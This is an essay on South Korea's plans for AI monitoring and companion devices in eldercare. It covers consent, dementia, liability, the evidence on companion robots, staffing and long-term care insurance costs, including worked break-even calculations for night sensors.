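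Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes an amendment that requires the government, when making policy, to hear from people who have difficulty using AI. Jung's *ASEM forum calls for age-inclusive AI* (2026) reports that experts at a September forum in Seoul, co-hosted by the National Human Rights Commission, wanted older people to take an active part in developing AI as well. The welfare ministry could start by including older people on the committee that will oversee the road map. The committee's announced members come from government, business, research and the care field, with no mention of older people.

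The promised ethics guidelines for care may not change much. The government published national AI ethics principles in August 2026, including one on privacy, but experts said the principles lack legal force and specific standards, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). The ministry could make the care guidelines binding by writing them into the contracts for 2028.

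### Cameras have stricter rules than radar

Nursing homes have had to install cameras since 22 June 2023, mainly to prevent abuse and keep residents safe, according to the official registration manual, *장기요양기관 CCTV 등록 관련 전산 매뉴얼* (2024). The cameras must be in shared living rooms, corridors, dining rooms and bedrooms, among other places. But a home may film in a bedroom only if all its residents, or all their guardians, agree, according to 보건복지부's *장기요양기관 CCTV 설치·운영 관련 Q&A* (2023). Otherwise the home must disconnect the recorder. If each person in a four-bed room had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, about a third of such rooms would not be filmed.

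Homes must keep the footage for at least 60 days, and the cameras may not record sound.

Lawmakers wrote these rules for cameras, not for radar, smart diapers or AI speakers. A radar unit could monitor a bedroom where one resident had vetoed the camera, and an AI speaker picks up the sound that cameras may not record. The data protection law still applies to both devices, but a rule for shared bedrooms should depend on what a device reveals about people, whether or not it has a camera.

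Families may not be the best judges of how much monitoring is acceptable. *노인복지시설 CCTV 설치에 대한 시설 종사자와 보호자의 인식*, a survey of 70 family caregivers and 66 workers in nine facilities, found that families had a more favourable view than workers of what cameras do. 김, 권 and colleagues (2023), in *장기요양기관 내 CCTV 의무 설치에 대한 이해관계자의 인식 비교*, surveyed 743 heads of facilities, 802 care workers and 864 family caregivers. Neither survey asked the residents, who live with the cameras. *노인복지시설의 윤리적인 CCTV 운영관리 방안 연구* compared older people's views with those of staff. The staff warned of harmful side effects and saw cameras as a stopgap against abuse, but the cameras would also monitor them at work.

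### When a person with dementia objects

In a hypothetical case, a widow in Mokpo agreed to sensors when her dementia was mild. Two years later, she says somebody is watching her, unplugs the speaker and hangs a towel over the radar. Her daughter in Seoul wants to keep all the devices, because the door sensor once raised the alarm when her mother went out at 3 a.m. one January.

The daughter cannot automatically decide for her. Korean welfare services often call whichever relative they contact the guardian (*bohoja*), but only a family court can appoint a legal guardian for an adult. Even when a court has appointed one, the Civil Code lets the person make their own decisions about personal matters as far as their condition allows. The road map would give users and "guardians" access to care records, so the ministry needs to specify which kind of guardian it means. At the Seoul symposium,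 speakers warned that older people may find it hard to give informed consent. They wanted settings that protect privacy by default and a clear role for relatives and other representatives.

Philosophers disagree about how much the widow's earlier agreement should count. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that choices people made while competent should govern their care after dementia, because those choices reflect what they thought gave their lives value. If the widow used to say that she wanted to stay at home whatever it took, his view favours keeping the sensors. Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people cannot foresee what living with dementia will be like, and that carers should protect the interests the person has now. On her view, the widow's feeling of being watched in her own home counts against keeping the sensors.

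Dresser's reply seems stronger here. The widow agreed to certain devices when she could still have them removed, and she may never have meant to give up that option. Perhaps she agreed mainly to please her daughter. If the operator has since added sensors or found new uses for the data, her original consent does not cover those either.

Even so, the service could remove some devices and keep others. A support worker could first find out what upsets her. If it is the voice from the speaker, the worker can remove the speaker, since a daily phone call could do much of its job. The worker could offer to move the radar to a less obvious place, but should tell her where it is and take it out if she still objects. The case for keeping the door sensor is stronger, because it responds to a serious and recent danger, does not stop her going out, and records little else. If she does not understand the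 danger of going out on a winter night, the service could keep the sensor for a month and then review the decision with somebody who works for neither the family nor the supplier.

If the mother understands the danger and still refuses the sensor, it should be removed. People without dementia are allowed to take such risks in their own homes. The daughter's fear is a good reason to offer her mother more visits, but it doesn't justify overriding her decision.

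In the US state of Nebraska, people who receive disability services can have a camera at home for remote support only if they chose it and their care plan records that choice, according to Nebraska DHHS's *HCBS 설정의 카메라* (2025). The Korean ministry could apply this rule to every device in a smart home and ask residents again every six months. 양승엽 points out that people who object after a company tells them about its AI may have no option except to give up the service. That is hardly a free choice for somebody who lives alone, so the ministry should also guarantee that people who say no keep their weekly visit.

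### Who answers for a missed alert

Suppose a man collapses at home and dies before anyone comes. Help may have failed to arrive because of a flat battery, a software error, a wrong phone number or a dismissed alert. His family would need the system's logs to find out which, and they do not have them.

Korea's Product Liability Act makes it somewhat easier to sue a manufacturer. A court can presume a defect if the victim was using the product normally, the harm came from something within the manufacturer's control, and such harm does not usually happen without a defect. The last condition is a problem for the family because a system that detects 90 percent of emergencies misses one in ten even when it works as intended. The act may also not apply to software on a remote server, since it covers manufactured goods. The family would still have to show that earlier help would have saved him.

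Insurance might not fill the gap. Care institutions must publish whether they hold liability insurance, but the official manual for registering their information does not require suppliers of assistive equipment to report professional liability cover. If the ministry adds monitoring systems to the assistive equipment list, their suppliers could be exempt too.

In *연결된 기계와 단절된 돌봄*, 김지민 and 김경민 argue that AI care hides the responsibility of the state and companies inside technical systems. The ministry could answer this criticism by making the local government that offers the service pay compensation first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The contracts could also set a minimum detection rate and a maximum response time, and require the operator to preserve the full logs after any death or serious injury and give the family a copy.

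### What companion devices do for loneliness

Companion devices raise the same questions about data, but people value them mainly for company. The best-known Korean study of the Hyodol doll is by 김선화 and colleagues (2020). It found that the doll relieved depressive symptoms in older people living alone in the community, according to the Seoul Welfare Foundation article by 남일성, one of the study's nine authors. Another author, 김지희, has the same name as the head of the company that makes the doll. 남일성 considers the evidence promising but says more research is needed.

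A study of this kind needs a comparison group because people tend to receive a doll when they are doing badly, and many would have felt somewhat better anyway. Suppose a programme selects people who score five points above average on a depression scale, and the correlation between two tests taken a few months apart is 0.7. Without treatment, their average on the second test will be about 3.5 points above the population's, an apparent improvement of 1.5 points. The doll also comes with a person who sets it up and returns to explain it, so a fair test would give the comparison group just as many visits.

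Published research on Naver's CareCall shows more about how people use the calls than about whether the calls reduce loneliness. In a 2023 study, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues, some of whom work for Naver, observed focus groups and interviewed 34 people, including users, developers and staff who monitored the calls. The calls eased some users' loneliness and reduced the staff's workload, but the developers had trouble controlling what the language model said. For a second study, published in 2024, the researchers analysed 1,252 call logs and interviewed nine users after Naver had given the system a memory of earlier calls. People told the system more about their health when it had this memory, and some worried about their privacy. Neither study randomly assigned people to receive calls, so neither can show how lonely the users would have been without them.

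Trials of Paro, the robotic seal, used stronger designs. Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility to sessions with Paro or their usual activities for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the control group. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) followed 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian facilities for ten weeks. Each facility used Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. People looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. But both versions made people's moods less flat than usual care did, and a standard rating of agitation showed no difference between the three groups.

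Some of the benefit may therefore come from holding a soft toy, or from the person who brings it. Hyodol is also a soft doll, so a Korean trial could give some people a doll without electronics. If the plain doll worked nearly as well, towns could offer company without collecting data.

남일성 has noticed that institutions using the same robot disagree about whether it helps, and suspects that differences in leadership, training and the relationship between staff and users may be the reason. A town that buys the same robot as another town may therefore not get the same results.

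### Whether a talking machine deceives

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argue in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that a robot cannot give older people the company they need. In their view, people want others to care about them, not just to feel cared for. A machine cares about no one, so a person who feels loved by it is mistaken about something important. A company that encourages this mistake wrongs the person, even if the person is happier. The Sparrows also expect that care providers under pressure to cut costs will replace staff with robots.

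In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey accept that robots can make older people safer and more independent, but they worry about deception, less human contact, and a loss of privacy, liberty and control. They also worry about treating adults like children, which is an obvious risk with a doll made to look seven years old.

One reply is that people can enjoy a pretence without believing it. Readers cry over characters in novels, and the former foster mother who called her robot her daughter presumably knew that it was not a child. A second reply is that the robot may fill time a person would otherwise spend alone, rather than replace a visit from a friend. Both replies are persuasive for people who understand what the device is and still get the same visits as before, but weaker for somebody with dementia who believes that the doll is a hungry child.

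The AI Basic Act requires suppliers to tell people in advance that a service uses generative AI, unless this is already obvious. They can do so in the terms of use, in a manual or on a screen, according to the lawyer 이광욱 in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026). NHN's AI appears on the phone as a care aide in her fifties. Someone with poor memory may read the notice but believe two months later that a real woman is calling. The supplier could make the AI remind people at the start of each call that it is an AI, or make it look less like a person.

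Users who know they are talking to a machine may still not realise that it passes on what they say. A grandmother may tell a doll about her sadness rather than worry her daughter, who may then see a low mood score in the app. This seems a more serious deception than the doll's childish voice, and it is easier to fix. The supplier could regularly show users who sees their answers, and let them keep a subject private unless they are in danger.

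The argument about neglect is a prediction that planners will cut human care because a machine is there, so it does not depend on what the user believes. In *소셜 돌봄 로봇(SCR)의 돌봄 윤리*, 김 reviewed 16 papers from 2020 to 2025 on care ethics and companion robots and concluded that the robots should support existing relationships, not cut costs or replace workers. The ministry agrees in principle, but whether the robots are used this way will depend on budgets and staffing rules.

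### Whether saved time will reach residents

The government says it wants to keep people at the centre of services that need a personal touch, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. But the ministry's target for more time with the public covers only welfare officials, 신 reports. The ministry has not announced one for care workers.

The Korean nursing home that cut its night patrols by 90 minutes shows why a target would help. Divided among its 30 residents, the saved time is three minutes each per night. If the home instead shortened a night worker's hours by 90 minutes, it would save roughly 7.5 million won a year at the average care worker's pay of about 13,700 won an hour, before any extra pay for night work. That gives a manager who is short of money a good reason to cut the hours. Japan goes further by letting some homes with sensors roster fewer night staff.

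Staffing rules change how nursing homes operate, but not always as lawmakers intend. Min Chen and David Grabowski (2015) found that when California and Ohio raised their minimum staffing requirements, hours of nursing care per resident rose by about 5 percent and serious violations of care standards fell. But because the rules counted all nursing staff alike and didn't cover other workers, homes employed fewer professional nurses relative to aides and cut staff in jobs such as cleaning and catering. Nursing staff may have spent some of the extra care hours on work that cleaners used to do.

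Several US states raised payments to nursing homes on condition that the money went to staff pay or benefits, and this had a modest effect. Zhanlian Feng and colleagues (2010) found that hours of care from nursing aides rose by 3 to 4 percent per resident in the years after states adopted such schemes. In England, where councils have offered alarms and sensors at home for years, John Woolham and colleagues surveyed councils in 2016 and 2017 and found that saving money was a major reason for using them.

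South Korea requires one care worker for every 2.1 residents, which would stop a home at that minimum from cutting its total staff. The home could still move a worker from the bedside to the laundry, and homes that now employ more people than the rule requires could still cut staff. The ministry could ask facilities that receive public money for sensors to keep their staffing hours unchanged for two years. Independent observers could then visit at random times and note whether each worker was with a resident. If workers were with residents about 30 percent of the time, 400 independent observations would measure that share to within about 4.5 percentage points.

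A similar condition for private homes would be easier to check. The customized care program already sends support workers once or twice a week, so the ministry could guarantee that residents who accept sensors or a companion device will not lose visits because of them. Local governments could then publish the number and length of visits to homes with and without the devices.

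## Who pays after the pilots

The government will pay for the 2027 trials out of its own budget, but it could not equip the whole country that way. It asked for 69.1 billion won for the road map in 2027, which would be about 122,000 won for each of the 567,000 people in the customized care program, roughly the price of a cheap smartwatch. Wider use will depend largely on long-term care insurance, which may use up its reserve by 2030.

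### What the budget covers

세계일보 reports totals of 25.6 billion won in 2026 and 69.1 billion in 2027 for the whole road map. These presumably include the AI for welfare offices as well as the smart homes and facilities. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the government can work out what one smart home costs.

The National Assembly may also have changed the 2027 figure. It added 10.3 trillion won to the government's proposals and cut 6.2 trillion, according to 세계일보's *국회심의서 '4.1조원' 역대 최대 순증…국가채무비율 0.3%p 개선*. The main additions included 18.1 billion won to help film and video makers pay for AI subscriptions and 15 billion for swarms of AI-controlled military drones, but nothing for care technology. A change of a few billion won would be too small to list among the main additions, so the 69.1 billion won figure is still unconfirmed.

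Care is a small part of the government's spending on AI. The budget for physical AI across all ministries is due to rise from 900 billion won to 3.1 trillion in 2027, according to *정부, 내년 피지컬 AI 확 키운다…9천억→3조 1000억* (김, 2026). Tests of physical AI at small and medium-sized manufacturers alone will get 172.8 billion won, two and a half times the road map's total.

### Research money

The main Korean reports give no budget for the two joint research programmes, one on AI and sensors from 2027 to 2029 and the other on physical AI and robots from 2028 to 2030. 신 reported in April that the welfare ministry will handle applied research on problems in care, and the science ministry basic technology such as data platforms.

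Báo Mới puts the robot programme at about 100 billion won over the three years. The Vietnamese site relied on a technology bulletin from Vietnam's consulate in Busan, and neither 세계일보 nor 신 mentions such a sum, so the figure is best treated as a rumour until the ministry confirms it. If it is right, the government would spend about 33 billion won a year on care robots. In its five-year plan for the insurance, *제3차 장기요양기본계획(안)* (2023), it set aside about 27 billion won for eldercare technology from 2023 to 2027, or 5.4 billion a year.

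The science ministry has a separate humanoid programme worth 50.4 billion won from 2026 to 2030. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology leads it, with LG Electronics among the partners, according to 머니투데이's *'세계 최고 수준' 한국형 휴머노이드, 2030년 우리의 일상 속으로* (2026). The partners plan to build at least 20 robots for hospitals and welfare facilities and to test them in a real hospital in 2029. Each robot is meant to work eight hours a day for a month and complete at least 90 percent of its tasks. Lee Jong-won, who heads the project, says humanoids shown so far complete about 30 percent.

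The tasks are light cleaning, tidying up, and collecting and sorting rubbish. If the project succeeds, care workers will have fewer chores but will still do all the lifting.

### Three ways to pay for a device

The ministry wants to use the assistive equipment list, higher insurance payments to facilities, and vouchers to spread devices that prove useful. The table combines the plan with the insurance's ordinary rules.

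| | Assistive equipment list | Payments to facilities | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People with an insurance grade who live at home | Residents of care facilities | Whoever the ministry makes eligible |
| Who decides | The ministry, after the National Health Insurance Service reviews the product | The ministry, with the Long-Term Care Committee | The ministry, within its yearly budget |
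| How long it takes | No deadline yet for the promised quick listing | Rates normally change once a year | No date yet |
| What the user pays | 15 percent, less on a low income | 20 percent, less on a low income | Not yet set |
| Devices so far | Automatic toileting devices, wandering detectors and others | None | None named |

The list is the most developed of these. It already covers the two devices named in the table, as 홍 reports, along with ordinary equipment such as walking frames and electric beds. Makers used to need two approvals, one for the type of device and another for the product. In the *제3차 장기요양기본계획(안)*, the government proposed a single review from 2024 and temporary cover for new kinds of device while it tests them. A diaper sensor was one of the first products to get temporary cover.

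But each person can get only 1.6 million won of equipment a year through the list. That could cover the rent on a few sensors, but not a machine that moves someone from bed to wheelchair. The list also doesn't help a nursing home buy a lift, because nursing home residents can't get equipment through it.

The list also excludes most people in the customized care program. People with an insurance grade normally cannot join the program, and people without a grade cannot use the list. Yet the smart home, which covers the time between short visits, suits them best. To reach them, the ministry would have to offer vouchers or pay for the devices from the program's budget. Either way, the money would come from taxes, and finance officials could cut it in the yearly budget.

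Facility payments are simpler to administer because the insurance already pays every facility a daily rate for each resident. The Long-Term Care Committee includes representatives of contributors, so the ministry will have to persuade them the devices are worth the money.

### An insurance fund with little to spare

Long-term care insurance took in 13.7 trillion won in 2022 and spent 12.0 trillion, according to the *제3차 장기요양기본계획(안)*. The state adds about 20 percent to what contributors pay. The government expected the number of people with an insurance grade to grow from 1.02 million in 2022 to 1.45 million in 2027 and 1.6 million in 2030.

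In its latest long-term fiscal projection, from September 2025, the finance ministry expected the insurance to fall into deficit in 2026 and use up its reserve in 2030. The committee will probably raise contributions before the reserve runs out. Even so, the government plans to bring devices into public care in the years when the fund will be shortest of money.

South Korea has room to raise more from contributions. The long-term care insurance rate for 2026 is 0.9448 percent of income, according to 한국보건사회연구원. An employee earning three million won a month pays about 14,200 won, and the employer pays the same. South Korea spent 0.55 percent of its GDP on the insurance in 2022, while Japan spent 1.73 percent on its scheme in 2020 and Germany 1.39 percent. But contributions will have to rise sharply just to maintain today's services as the population ages, and the unions also want money for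 wages.

Home monitoring could become a noticeable expense. Suppose a set of sensors rents for 30,000 won a month, an invented price, and all 949,000 people the government expected to use home care in 2027 get one. The insurance would pay 85 percent of the rent, or about 290 billion won a year, which equals 2.4 percent of its total spending in 2022.

The fund could recover this if monitoring kept people out of care facilities. In 2022 it spent an average of about 22.3 million won on each person in a facility and 10.6 million on each person using home care, a difference of 11.7 million. The insurance pays 306,000 won of the rent per person a year, so monitoring would pay for itself if about 26 in every 1,000 users spent the year at home instead of in a facility. The real number would be higher, because people about to move into a facility already use more home care than average. The British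 ATTILA trial found no significant effect of this kind, so the ministry cannot assume one.

### Developers or buyers

Developers have received most of the public money for which amounts have been published. The six grants that the Seoul Welfare Foundation gave to nursing homes in 2026 total about 42 million won, roughly 1/600 of the road map's budget for that year.

The ministries have partly accepted the criticism. In April they said they wanted to prevent promising technology from disappearing unused and to widen demand for it, as 신 reports. Song Yun-a would go further and prioritize purchase subsidies and higher fees for facilities. In KDI's survey, 51.8 percent of facilities said they would adopt robots if they received a subsidy.

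Giving money to buyers creates demand, and it also means developers have to satisfy the people who use the machines rather than the officials who award research grants. Nursing home managers choosing between lifts, for example, will probably check which ones fit through the bathroom door.

Other critics object to giving technology priority at all. Asia Business Daily reported that analysts at a November 2025 forum, hosted by the lawmaker Kim Sunmin and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said the welfare ministry's growing AI budget served industrial growth more than public services. The analysts, who were discussing both health care and welfare, also thought the ministry was overlooking staff shortages. Moving money from robot makers to the nursing homes that buy the robots would not address this objection.

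The state also has good reason to wait until a device has shown its benefit before funding it. A purchase grant pays the same amount whether staff use the machine every day or leave it in a cupboard, as staff did with the lifting robot in the Japanese care home that James Wright studied. If buyers know the state will pay half, makers have less reason to lower prices. An insurance payment is also hard to withdraw once hundreds of homes have built it into their budgets.

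No one can show that a device helps in ordinary nursing homes if those homes cannot afford it. The 12 trial facilities will also get help from engineers, which other homes will not have.

A sensible compromise would be for the government to pay the rent on new devices for a year or two and require homes to report how often staff use them. Homes could return machines their workers dislike, and the makers would lose the rental income. Ordinary electric lifts need no trial because their main benefits are well known, so the ministry could help homes buy them now and keep paying for humanoids from the research budget.

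### What night sensors must save

Care workers earn an average of 13,700 won an hour, and social insurance contributions and severance pay raise the employer's cost to about 16,000 won. To break even, a device must therefore save about 62 hours of work a year, or ten minutes a day, for every million won it costs annually.

The Seoul grant of about seven million won per home, which AsiaNews reports, is a real sum to start from. Suppose a home with 30 residents spends all of it on night sensors, with 4.5 million for the beds and 2.5 million for the network and a central screen. The split is an assumption, and so are the following costs:

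- The equipment lasts five years, and upkeep costs ten percent of the purchase price each year.
- The home trains all 15 care workers for four hours, then trains five new ones in each of the next four years, because care workers change employers often.

| Cost over five years | Home with 30 residents | Rural home with 10 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Bed sensors | 4.5 million won | 1.5 million won |
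| Network and central screen | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Upkeep | 3.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Extra travel for technicians | None | 2.0 million |
| Training | 2.2 million | 0.7 million |
| Total | 12.7 million | 8.7 million |
| Time to save each night | 26 minutes | 18 minutes |

The larger home has to save 26 minutes a night to break even. The Korean nursing home that introduced night monitoring cut its patrols by 90 minutes, so sensors at this price look like a bargain. If the larger home saved as much, it could handle about 21 needless alarms a night, at three minutes each, before losing money.

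These sensors cost only 150,000 won per bed, but better ones could cost several times as much. If all the equipment cost four times as much, the home would have to save 91 minutes a night, slightly more than the Korean home achieved.

The technology also saves staff time, but a home that already employs the legal minimum of care workers cannot cut its total hours. The ministry has said it wants the time saved to go to residents. The owner then pays 2.5 million won a year for better care but earns no extra income. This is the strongest reason for the insurance to cover the cost.

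The insurance could afford cheap night sensors even with its fund in deficit. An extra 233 won per resident a day would cover the larger home's costs, and a resident paying the usual 20 percent would owe about 1,400 won a month. Covering the rest for all 179,000 people living in care facilities at the end of 2022 would cost the insurance about 12 billion won a year, or 0.3 percent of its 2022 spending on facility care. If all the equipment cost four times as much, the bill would still be just under one percent of that spending.

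A care home may recover the price of a lift through fewer staff injuries even if each transfer takes as long as before, so counting only the hours saved misses much of the benefit. Chhokar and colleagues (2005) followed a Canadian care hospital for three years after it installed ceiling lifts and found that injury claims and lost working days fell.

Humanoids are much harder to justify by the same calculation. At 499 dollars a month, the household robot Neo would cost nearly ten million won a year, so it would have to save about 100 minutes of work every day to cover its cost. Since it is not suited to lifting people, that time would have to come from laundry, tidying and carrying.

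### Why a small rural home needs more

The rural home in the table needs to save 18 minutes a night to break even, compared with 26 for the larger home, but it also has fewer residents to save time on. If the time saved falls in proportion to the number of residents, the rural home's night worker gains 30 minutes instead of 90. Five needless alarms a night, at three minutes each, would cut that gain to 15 minutes, which is below break-even.

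A home with a third as many residents needs more than a third of the network, and a technician's trip costs the same however many beds the home has. A small home also probably has only one worker on duty at night, so saving time would not let it roster fewer people.

A worker alone with ten residents in a rural home may still need the sensors more than anyone in a city. While busy in one bedroom, the worker cannot hear a fall in another, and the nearest hospital may be far away. If the sensors bring help sooner, they should not be judged in such a home by whether they break even.

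A flat payment of 233 won per resident would cover less than half of the rural home's costs of about 480 won. The ministry plans to start with public facilities in depopulating areas, so it will face this shortfall from the start. It could pay every home a fixed sum for the network and a smaller amount for each bed, and let the homes in a county share one technician.
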